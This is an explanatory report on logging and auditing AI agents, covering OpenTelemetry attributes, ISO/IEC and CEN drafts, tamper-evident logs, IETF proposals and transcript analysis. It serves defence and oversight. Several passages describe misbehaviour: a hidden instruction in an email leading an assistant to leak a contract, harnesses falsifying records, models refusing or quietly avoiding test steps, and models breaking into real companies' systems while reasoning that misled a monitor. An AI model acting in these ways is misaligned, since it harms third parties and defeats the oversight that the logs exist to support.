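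Here are two spans from the email case, the model call that requested the email and the tool call that sent it:

```
Span:      chat model-4
Trace ID:  5b8e0c7714fd4a0e9a3d62c1f07be925
Span ID:   a91f03bb27d4e650
Start:     2026-03-03T09:14:11Z
  gen_ai.operation.name       = chat
  gen_ai.provider.name        = example_provider
  gen_ai.request.model        = model-4
  gen_ai.response.model       = model-4.1.2
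  gen_ai.request.temperature  = 0.7
  gen_ai.request.seed         = 51893
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens   = 18530
  gen_ai.usage.output_tokens  = 160

Span:      execute_tool send_mail
Trace ID:  5b8e0c7714fd4a0e9a3d62c1f07be925
Span ID:   3c60d2e8b1f7495a
Start:     2026-03-03T09:14:15Z
  gen_ai.operation.name       = execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name            = send_mail
```

The conventions record the model that the harness requested separately from the model that generated the response. This is useful because a provider may switch a general name like "model-4" to a new version without notice.

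The example lacks the recipient, the attachment and everything the model read or wrote. The conventions have attributes for these, but software that follows them leaves them empty by default. Greptime notes that a company has to switch on the capture of prompts and answers. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture them but required a way to turn this off, partly because users may type in personal information. The drawback of leaving them out, according to the monitoring company OpenObserve, is that diagnosing a bad answer from a language model usually means reading the prompt and the answer, whereas engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data. A deployer that keeps the default settings will get roughly the metadata-only record described in the previous section.

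The names are not yet settled. OpenTelemetry's conventions move from Development to Release Candidate to Stable. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* was still at Development, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the same status. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, the project tells makers of logging software that follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change the version it uses by default, so customers have to opt in to the newer names. Two companies can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same thing, such as the provider attribute, which used to be called "gen_ai.system".

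The project also has a separate OpenTelemetry repository for generative AI, which covers the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. If tool operators also adopt these conventions, an investigator could read the harness's and the tool server's logs in the same terms.

### ISO/IEC 24970, clause by clause

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have a much broader draft, which covers every kind of AI system, from chatbots to factory sensors. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are adopting it in parallel, and national members voted on the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), until February 2026.

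Clause 5 describes what logs are and what they can contain, including inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and notes that people add by hand. A log entry can have a timestamp, a source, an event code, the content and a severity level. ISO uses "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements, of which there are fewer. Logging must make it possible to connect related events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing events, explain any limits imposed for privacy, specify the data structures and describe how the system handles failures such as full log memory.

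Clause 6 bases the choice of which events to detect and log on risk. For example, a company could log more often during a cyberattack. The clause recommends a standard timestamp format and entries in the order the events happened. It also has a subsection on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which would help detect a harness that stops writing its log.

Clause 7 sorts logging triggers into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and the outcomes of those requests. Automated monitoring covers events such as a detected attack, unwanted bias, or model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs). Human oversight covers interventions by people. In the email case, the attack could prompt an entry only if some software noticed the hidden instruction, but the employee's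 request and its outcome could each still prompt one.

Clause 8 divides the information to log into required and recommended items. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, messages and severity, as well as the system's response to the error, such as retries and notices to the user. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These items would document a crash better than a leak in which every step succeeded.

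Clause 9 covers storage and access, with separate provisions for third parties, AI users and AI providers. According to VDE, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. That would at least give outside investigators a recognised way to obtain the logs.

Annex A of the draft contains an information model, which is a sample data structure. The contents list from the German standards body DIN, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows a table of "event models" in the annex. It marks the annex as informative, which means that companies can adapt the model or ignore it.

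### The European draft

A second text, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, connects this general standard to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events. It cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of the international text part of its own requirements. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European one maps it to the law. If the EU formally adopts the European standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

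The European draft is more specific about purpose. Logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale and let deployers monitor the system in operation. Providers must set the level of traceability based on how serious and reversible the possible harm is. The definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so a filter that failed to run would count.

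Its definition of harm may be too narrow for an investigator. It covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, but damage to property only where that could lead to one of these. The theft of the contract might therefore count as harm if it exposed someone's personal data, but probably not if it revealed only prices.

Neither standard had been published by 5 December 2026. On that date, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* was still listed as a final draft, the stage it had reached by June. The European draft opened for public comment on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. If it gets a positive result at the comment stage, it could go to publication without a further formal vote, under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

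### Fixed names or a free hand

ISO/IEC 24970 does not require a fixed schema (a set list of fields with set names and formats), so two companies could both follow it and produce logs that a program couldn't combine without translating them first. For example, one might record a failed tool call as "error, severity 3" and the other as a sentence of text. Each company has to document its data structures, so an investigator working on one incident could interpret the logs, but a researcher comparing 50 companies would have to translate 50 different formats.

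According to the draft's introduction, one reason for leaving it open is that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and this changes over time. Another reason is that a list of fields written for chatbots would be of little use for a camera that inspects welds. A fixed list can also go out of date quickly, as OpenTelemetry's renamed attributes show.

Without some shared names, however, companies will log whatever their own products need. For example, the usage record in *AI Usage Tracking*, from the software-development company GitLab, requires a time, a user and an event type. Anything else, such as the model version, would have to go into an optional field for extras. That is sensible for showing customers how much they use a feature, but another company's extras would look different.

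Fields with the same name can still hold different quantities. Suppose 9,400 of the 18,530 input tokens in the example span came from a cache, a temporary store that saves the provider from processing the same text twice. Anthropic's API reports cached tokens separately from "input_tokens", so that field would show 9,130, while another provider might include the cached tokens and show 18,530. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Logs are comparable only if each field has a shared definition as well as a shared name, and companies are required to fill it in. OpenTelemetry can supply the names and many of the definitions, but companies don't have to use it.

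A company could use ISO/IEC 24970 to decide which events to log and OpenTelemetry's attributes to record them. For pooled statistics, a small mandatory set of fixed fields would probably help more than either standard alone.

### What vendors already record

Much of the necessary technology already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to oversee AI models in use, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and a lighter survey of Amazon's Bedrock. Fifteen of them, including most of those closest to logging, received the top rating, "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially.

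| Mechanism | Rating | Offered by (of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Separate counts for cached and reasoning tokens | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Account identity and request tracing | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Region that served the request | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Signed tool calls and agent traces | Currently deployable | 2 |
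| Energy use for each request | Speculative | 0 |

The rating covers the technology but not its use for oversight. For example, Ansari defines account identity and request tracing to include access for regulators or auditors under documented procedures. But the evidence is security certificates, identity checks, retention settings and audit logs for customers, none of which gives regulators access. The identity is also that of the account holder, so in the email case the provider would know which company called the model but not necessarily which employee.

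The evidence for token counts is uneven too. For Google's reasoning tokens, Ansari cites a setting that controls how much the model reasons rather than a count of the tokens it used. Signing a trace is a way to prove that nobody has altered it, but the rating for signed traces applies only to a weaker form in which the provider vouches for its own record.

Ansari worked from copies of vendors' documentation dated 22 May 2026 and did not test the products. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed on five, and rated the other two, including signed traces, one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for close ratings and 0.53 without it. Seven ratings are too few for either figure to be precise. The ratings leave out open-weight models that people run themselves.

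Ansari also considered 12 kinds of adversary who might try to defeat each mechanism, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as user and deployer. Account identity and request tracing was relevant to six of them and adequate against only two. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The high readiness ratings therefore apply mainly to companies willing to cooperate.

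### Could regulators use existing telemetry?

Telemetry is the data that software sends out about its own operation, including logs, traces and summary figures such as response times. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, proposes that regulators use the telemetry companies already collect instead of inventing new forms. Telemetry can show how often a filter fires, which a written safety policy can't. Companies also use these figures to run their business, so the choice of figures reveals what a company is trying to achieve. For example, a company that tracks the length of conversations may end up designing its product to prolong them. The newsletter suggests that companies could meet the monitoring duties in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by giving regulators secure, limited access to this data. It also suggests that open standards like OpenTelemetry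 would make the data comparable.

This would be cheap, and it would work well for measuring how much people use a system and how often its safeguards act. It would be less useful for understanding incidents. Companies choose their measurements for commercial reasons, and most of those measurements would record the email leak as a successful task. Engineers can track response times from a small sample without content, so a regulator who relied on their data would have the same gaps. Companies might also stop measuring something, or define it more favourably, once they knew that a regulator was watching.

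Privacy and commercial secrecy remain obstacles. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring the training of a model, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. Regulators could be shown only totals, but they would then have to trust that the company had calculated them correctly.

The newsletter's author asked ChatGPT for telemetry about the author's own use and received detailed statistics, including 24 days of activity in a month. The author then counted 29 days in the downloaded conversation records. Most of the other figures that the author could check also differed from the records, and the author concedes that the model probably made some of them up. A regulator would get its figures from the company's systems rather than from a chatbot, but would still need an independent source to check them against.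 Customers provide one for token counts, since they pay by the token and have reason to dispute a wrong bill, but outsiders have no comparable way to check how often a filter fired.

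## How a log can be made hard to alter

After the email leak, several parties might try to alter the log. The employer operates the harness, so it can edit whatever the harness stores, and it might want to hide that its outgoing filter did not act on the "confidential" mark. An intruder would want to remove the traces of the theft. If the assistant can write to the folder that holds its log, the next hidden instruction might cause it to delete the entries.

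A trustworthy log needs integrity, completeness and truthful capture. Integrity means that nobody has changed a record since the harness wrote it. Completeness means that every event has a record. Truthful capture means that each record was accurate when the harness wrote it. This fails if, for example, the harness logs "email sent" when the mail server refused the message.

Cryptography is very good at protecting integrity. It does much less for the other two.

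### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. A hash chain uses this to tie each record to all the records before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent sessions, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

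If someone changes the recipient in span 6 of the email case to a colleague's address, an auditor who recomputes h_6 gets a different value from the stored one. If the editor also replaces h_6, h_7 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Harmless formatting differences also break the chain (0.7 and 0.70 have different hashes), so everyone who checks it has to write the records out in exactly the same way.

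The weakness is that someone who edits the log can recompute the whole chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of about 48 microseconds to record and chain one event. At that speed, rewriting a chain of a million records takes under a minute, and the new chain is valid.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries made before an attacker takes over the machine. In the version published as *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with its hash, and destroys the old key. A trusted server holds the starting key and can recompute the rest. An intruder therefore can't forge entries made before the break-in. The intruder can still delete them, but the server will detect this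 when it next checks the log. The intruder can also write anything in entries made after the break-in. The method does little against an operator who controls the machine from the start and can copy every key.

### Merkle trees

Checking a record in a simple chain means working through the records around it, which is slow for a large log and may expose other people's data. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logger hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, is left.

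The email case has eight records if record 0 holds the fields for the whole interaction and records 1 to 7 hold the spans. To prove that record 6, the outgoing email, is in the log, the company gives the auditor that record and three hashes. The auditor then computes:

```
A    = H(record 6)
B    = H(A || hash of record 7)
C    = H(hash of records 4-5 || B)
root = H(hash of records 0-3 || C)
```

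If the result matches the root that the company published earlier, the record was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since. The auditor does this check without seeing the other seven records. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million records fit in a tree with 20 levels of pairing (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a version for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that an event was present, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. It can also prove that today's log contains everything that yesterday's did, in the same order. Without such a proof, a company could rewrite the log from an earlier point to make itself look better, then show the original and the rewritten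 log to different auditors.

Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree to keep public logs of the certificates that identify websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates. Those logs can be public because the certificates themselves are public. A company's AI log can't be public, but the company can publish the root of the log's tree because the root reveals nothing useful about the records.

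### Lodging the hash with an outsider

All these checks compare the log with an earlier hash. If the operator holds the only copy of that hash, it can replace both the log and the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. Someone else has to hold the latest hash. Someone also has to compare it with the log because, as Crosby and Wallach observe, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

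Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final record because there was no later record to check it against. Sealing the records into Merkle batches also caught that edit. Only a root stored externally exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the history.

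Their outside record was a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that posting one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, an intruder would have at most 100 seconds to alter records before the next root was posted.

A blockchain makes most sense when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that agree on one in advance. Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. In the email case, the employer and the office suite could swap hashes every hour, and neither could rewrite an old log without the other's help. For most deployers, swapping hashes or sending a daily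 email to an auditor would probably be enough.

### Signatures and trusted hardware

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot add convincing entries, but the operator can still sign a false record.

Signing is often the slowest part of secure logging. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. A logger can avoid most of this work by signing one root per batch of events. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system does this and uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. Either way, the overhead is tiny next to a model call that takes several seconds.

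A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. In this process, called attestation, the chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a protected key, and an outsider compares the hash with that of a published version. If the gateway between the assistant and its tools runs in such an area, the employer can't quietly replace it with one that skips logging certain calls. *HANSARD* (2026) keeps the signing keys of its recording components in a trusted execution environment so that the agent being recorded can't use them.

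Bindschaedler and colleagues leave an attested gateway to future work, so their overhead figures don't include one. *Right to History* cites an overhead of about 4% for an older design that put append-only memory inside the trusted part of a group of servers, but that figure is only a rough guide for an AI gateway. Overhead figures also leave out the need for outsiders to review each new version of the program and trust the chip's manufacturer. An operator with physical access to the machine may be able to attack the hardware, and Ansari lists subverting attestation among the threats from deployers. Attestation also covers only the traffic that passes through the gateway, so it can't show that the company has no other route to the mail server.

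### Events that were never logged

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing a log cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose every email in a log has the required approval. The agent may have sent only those emails, or it may also have sent an unapproved one that the harness left out. The records, hashes and signatures would be identical in both cases, as would any hash deposited with an outside party. A check that reads only these must give the same result in both cases, although the claim "a person approved every email" is true in the first and false in the second. The check therefore can't determine whether the claim is true. Disproving the claim is easier, since a single email without approval is enough, provided that the list of approvals is complete.

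In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness falsify its own records as it wrote them. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, so it did not detect the false records.

A harness can also lose records when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding research, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, and the saved records showed no sign of them.

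Careful reading is a poor way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

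### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record that the harness could not write to. A separate program logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file that changed. Comparing the two records in both directions exposed 64 of 66 alterations in runs whose rules the team had fixed beforehand, and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

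The model traffic alone would not have been enough. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the false result entered both records. The process log still held the failure code, which exposed all 11 false results. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a long office task that uses several outside services would be harder to cover.

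The operator kept this second record, so an outsider would still have to trust the operator. For 84 of the runs, the team retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched. An auditor could use such copies directly, but under zero data retention the provider would keep none. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

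Sequence numbers are an easier but partial remedy. HANSARD's recording components number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or memory writes, so a missing event leaves a gap. This works only if the component that assigns the numbers receives each event before anyone can suppress it. A harness that numbers entries as it writes them can skip an email and give its number to the next event. Deleting the last entries also leaves no gap, so an outsider can detect it only by knowing the last number assigned.

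Tool operators can also issue receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. In the case of the leaked contract, the office suite would sign a receipt for the outgoing email, and the harness could not forge or remove it. Each receipt contains hashes of the input and output rather than the text. It takes up 467 bytes and requires about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, not counting communication with the public log.

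Figuera acknowledges that a service can collude with the operator, that an action that calls no participating service produces no receipt, and that a public log might return only some of the receipts it holds. To detect missing receipts, owners could download the entire log or have services send receipts to several logs. The larger problem is that no service issues these receipts yet, and services have little reason to start.

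Users could also hold receipts. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever submits an event gets back a signed hash of the log and passes it on to auditors. A chatbot user with such a receipt could show that the company had logged a conversation it now denies. The receipt wouldn't help with actions the user never saw, such as emails the assistant sent.

An employer's log can be checked against the model provider's billing records, which already exist and come from a company with its own reason to count correctly. The four model calls in the email case used 48,560 input tokens. If the employer deleted span 5, its log would add up to only 30,030. The difference would be too small to notice on a monthly invoice, because at 10,000 similar interactions a day, one missing call is about 0.004% of a single day's input tokens. The provider would have to list each request separately on its bill. Even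 then, the bill would show that a call was missing but not what it contained, and it would not cover tool calls.

A mail gateway's log fills that last gap, but matching it to the agent's log can be ambiguous. In Zhao's constructed example, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log has three. The harness may have dropped an entry, or a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. The email assistant has this problem because it works through the employee's account, so the office suite would need to record which program sent each message. Zhao recommends that companies name an independent second writer for every class of consequential action, which seems to me the most useful rule in this area.

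### Drafts at the IETF

Several proposals for AI audit trails are under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. All are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

The most detailed proposal is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026). Its second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It is intended to become a standard, but the IETF status page listed the first version as an individual draft that no group had adopted. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, and signatures are optional. For high-risk systems, the harness or gateway must write a record before and after any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending an email. A crash between the two would then leave a first record with no second.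 The draft also recommends a recorder independent of the agent in more trusted deployments.

Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit records and allows only their hashes. An investigator could use a hash to confirm that a recovered copy of the stranger's message is genuine, but couldn't read the message from the log, so the company would have to store the text separately. The draft's references to other standards also need checking, since it describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as one about life-cycle processes.

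A working group has adopted a different draft, on identity management for agents. Zhao reports that its September 2026 version requires tamper-evident audit records but leaves an action's arguments out of the minimum fields. A compliant log could therefore show that the assistant sent an email but not who it was sent to.

Other drafts are narrower in scope. The IETF draft on agent conversations defines a format for signed records that companies can submit to transparency logs. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how to audit work that one party delegates to another. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has a governance platform sign the entries so that agents can't forge them, but the entries cover an agent's creation, changes of status and revocation, not individual actions such as sending an email. The last two drafts were set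 to expire on 19 and 27 November 2026.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

A log can be hard to alter and still allow a person's data to be deleted. The usual method is to encrypt each record's content with a separate key and build the chain over the encrypted text, as Schneier and Kelsey did. Destroying the key makes the content unreadable but leaves the encrypted text and its hash unchanged, so the chain remains valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, also clears the encrypted text. Its chain covers hashes of the content instead, and it records the deletion as a separate entry.

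The company has to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, and anything that could regenerate it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, one key for each batch generates the keys for all the events in it. Deleting the key for a single email therefore doesn't erase the email while the batch key exists. Deleting the batch key would also erase up to 99 other events, unless the company first saved their keys separately.

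Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" that holds the original hash, and has checkers accept the resulting break in the chain. This is risky because a company could replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone and give privacy as the reason. Destroying a key allows the same abuse. With either method, an auditor can see that a record is gone but can't tell whether removing it was justified.

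It is unclear whether any of this counts as erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person, and they don't claim that their method is legally sufficient. The metadata might still show that user U-208 searched the company's files at 09:14. Encrypted text left in storage is also safe only as long as no one can break the encryption.

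Hashes of unencrypted content are also a risk. Although a hash cannot be reversed, anyone who has it can hash likely search terms and look for a match, which would quickly reveal a short entry such as "parental leave". Sharif's draft recommends keeping such a hash in the tombstone, although it also tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form". Building the chain over encrypted text avoids this problem, as long as no hash of the original text remains elsewhere in the log.

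## How investigators have used AI logs

In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from its own models, each the log of one conversation or test run. A person reading one transcript a minute without stopping would need about 915 years to finish. Investigators therefore leave most of the reading to language models, and the reliability of their findings depends on how well they check those models' work.

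### How to read a large log

Dubois and colleagues recommend a seven-step procedure: define the purpose, organise the logs into a database, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is a program that labels transcripts. It can be a keyword search or a language model with written instructions.

Models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, so one team checked whether the test had worked as intended. The team read some low-scoring transcripts and found that the models sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few such cases, because models refuse in many different words. The team then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four classes: no refusal, partial refusal, outright refusal, and indirect refusal,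 where the model avoids the task without admitting it.

A researcher then labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner chose the same label, out of four, 99.0% of the time. On the simpler task of detecting any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the scanner flags), and 1 is perfect. Dubois and colleagues name both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner, so it's unclear which model produced these scores. After seeing the results, they widened the definition of indirect refusal and compared the new scanner with the same hand-labelled set, so the second comparison was not a fully independent test.

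Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend validating a scanner on transcripts that were not used to refine it. They studied the harder question of whether the agent or the test is at fault when an agent fails. They used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy.

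Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score measures how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. An agent with an 80% chance of success per attempt would do this only 33% of the time.

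The team compared other reviews of the tasks with its own manual one.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as flawed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | Reference | Reference |
| A separate team at Amazon | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Both models found nearly all the flawed tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Of the 35 tasks GPT-5 flagged, 12 were sound. The models are therefore useful for a first pass but poor as final judges. The human labels are also open to dispute. The two teams disagreed on nine tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after an automated one, which may have influenced them. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the scanner's labels from human raters.

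How much error is acceptable depends on the question. For a rare and serious event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues would concentrate on avoiding misses, since a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. Estimating how often something happens requires knowing both error rates, which then allow a correction:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

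Suppose a scanner flags 3% of an email assistant's interactions as leaks. If it catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless interactions, the true leak rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. A report that gave only the 3% figure would put the leak rate at nearly three times its true value.

### What carries over from tests to deployment

The seven steps also work for deployment logs, but a scanner's precision on a validation set does not carry over to them. Suppose a deployer has a million interactions, 100 of which contain leaks, and its scanner catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The scanner will find 99 leaks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags will be real. On a validation set that was half leaks, 99% of its flags would have been real.

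Validating a scanner also intrudes further on privacy, because someone has to read transcripts it did not flag to measure what it misses. In deployment, those transcripts are real people's conversations. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising test logs and limiting access to them, and deployment logs would need at least that much protection.

Test logs usually include the task, the correct answer and a score. A deployment log may not show what the user wanted or whether they got it. It can also contain text from attackers. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes continued the task in a transcript instead of grading the transcript, so an instruction hidden in an email might conceivably mislead the scanner as well as the assistant.

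Routine data cleaning can destroy evidence. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their database, which is sensible when comparing scores but could remove records of serious incidents. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents came from a run that ended when its session timed out.

### Claude in real companies' systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

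In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything and might never have found out without the logs.

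In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that its July search had missed. They included a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, the record of this intrusion would already have been gone.

It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is reassuring but not strong evidence that the search missed nothing, since a method that catches only half of such incidents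 would still catch all four one time in 16.

The transcripts contained the models' tool calls, the results and the models' reasoning, so investigators could establish fairly easily what the models had done. Explaining why they had done it was much harder. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had been told that they were offline, and in their reasoning traces they often described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on Claude's statements about what it believed.

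Anthropic changed its view after running experiments on the logs. It showed individual tool results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly judged about 1% of them to be real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise evidence that a system was real, but it interpreted that evidence differently in the middle of the task.

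Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Adding stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the network might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the edited transcript stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original plan, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

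Whether Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems depended mainly on whether access seemed permitted. The model had identified the company as real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate of contact with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. Two intrusions that look alike in a list of tool calls may therefore need different remedies.

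The internal research model's transcript had seemed the most encouraging, because the model recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This is a strong argument for keeping old model versions runnable, because a log records only one outcome, and an investigator who can't rerun the model can't tell whether that outcome was typical or lucky.

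Anthropic acknowledges that these methods have limits. Each replay starts in the middle of a run, so the model may just be continuing what it had already begun, and in the longer replays another Claude model invented the tools' replies. Language models graded many of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It found only weak evidence about what the models internally represented as true, and it found no single cause in their training.

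The reasoning traces also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. It seems best to scan each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and have someone review whatever either scan flags.

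In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Those two models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so it is hard to tell from the logs how they would behave in a real one.

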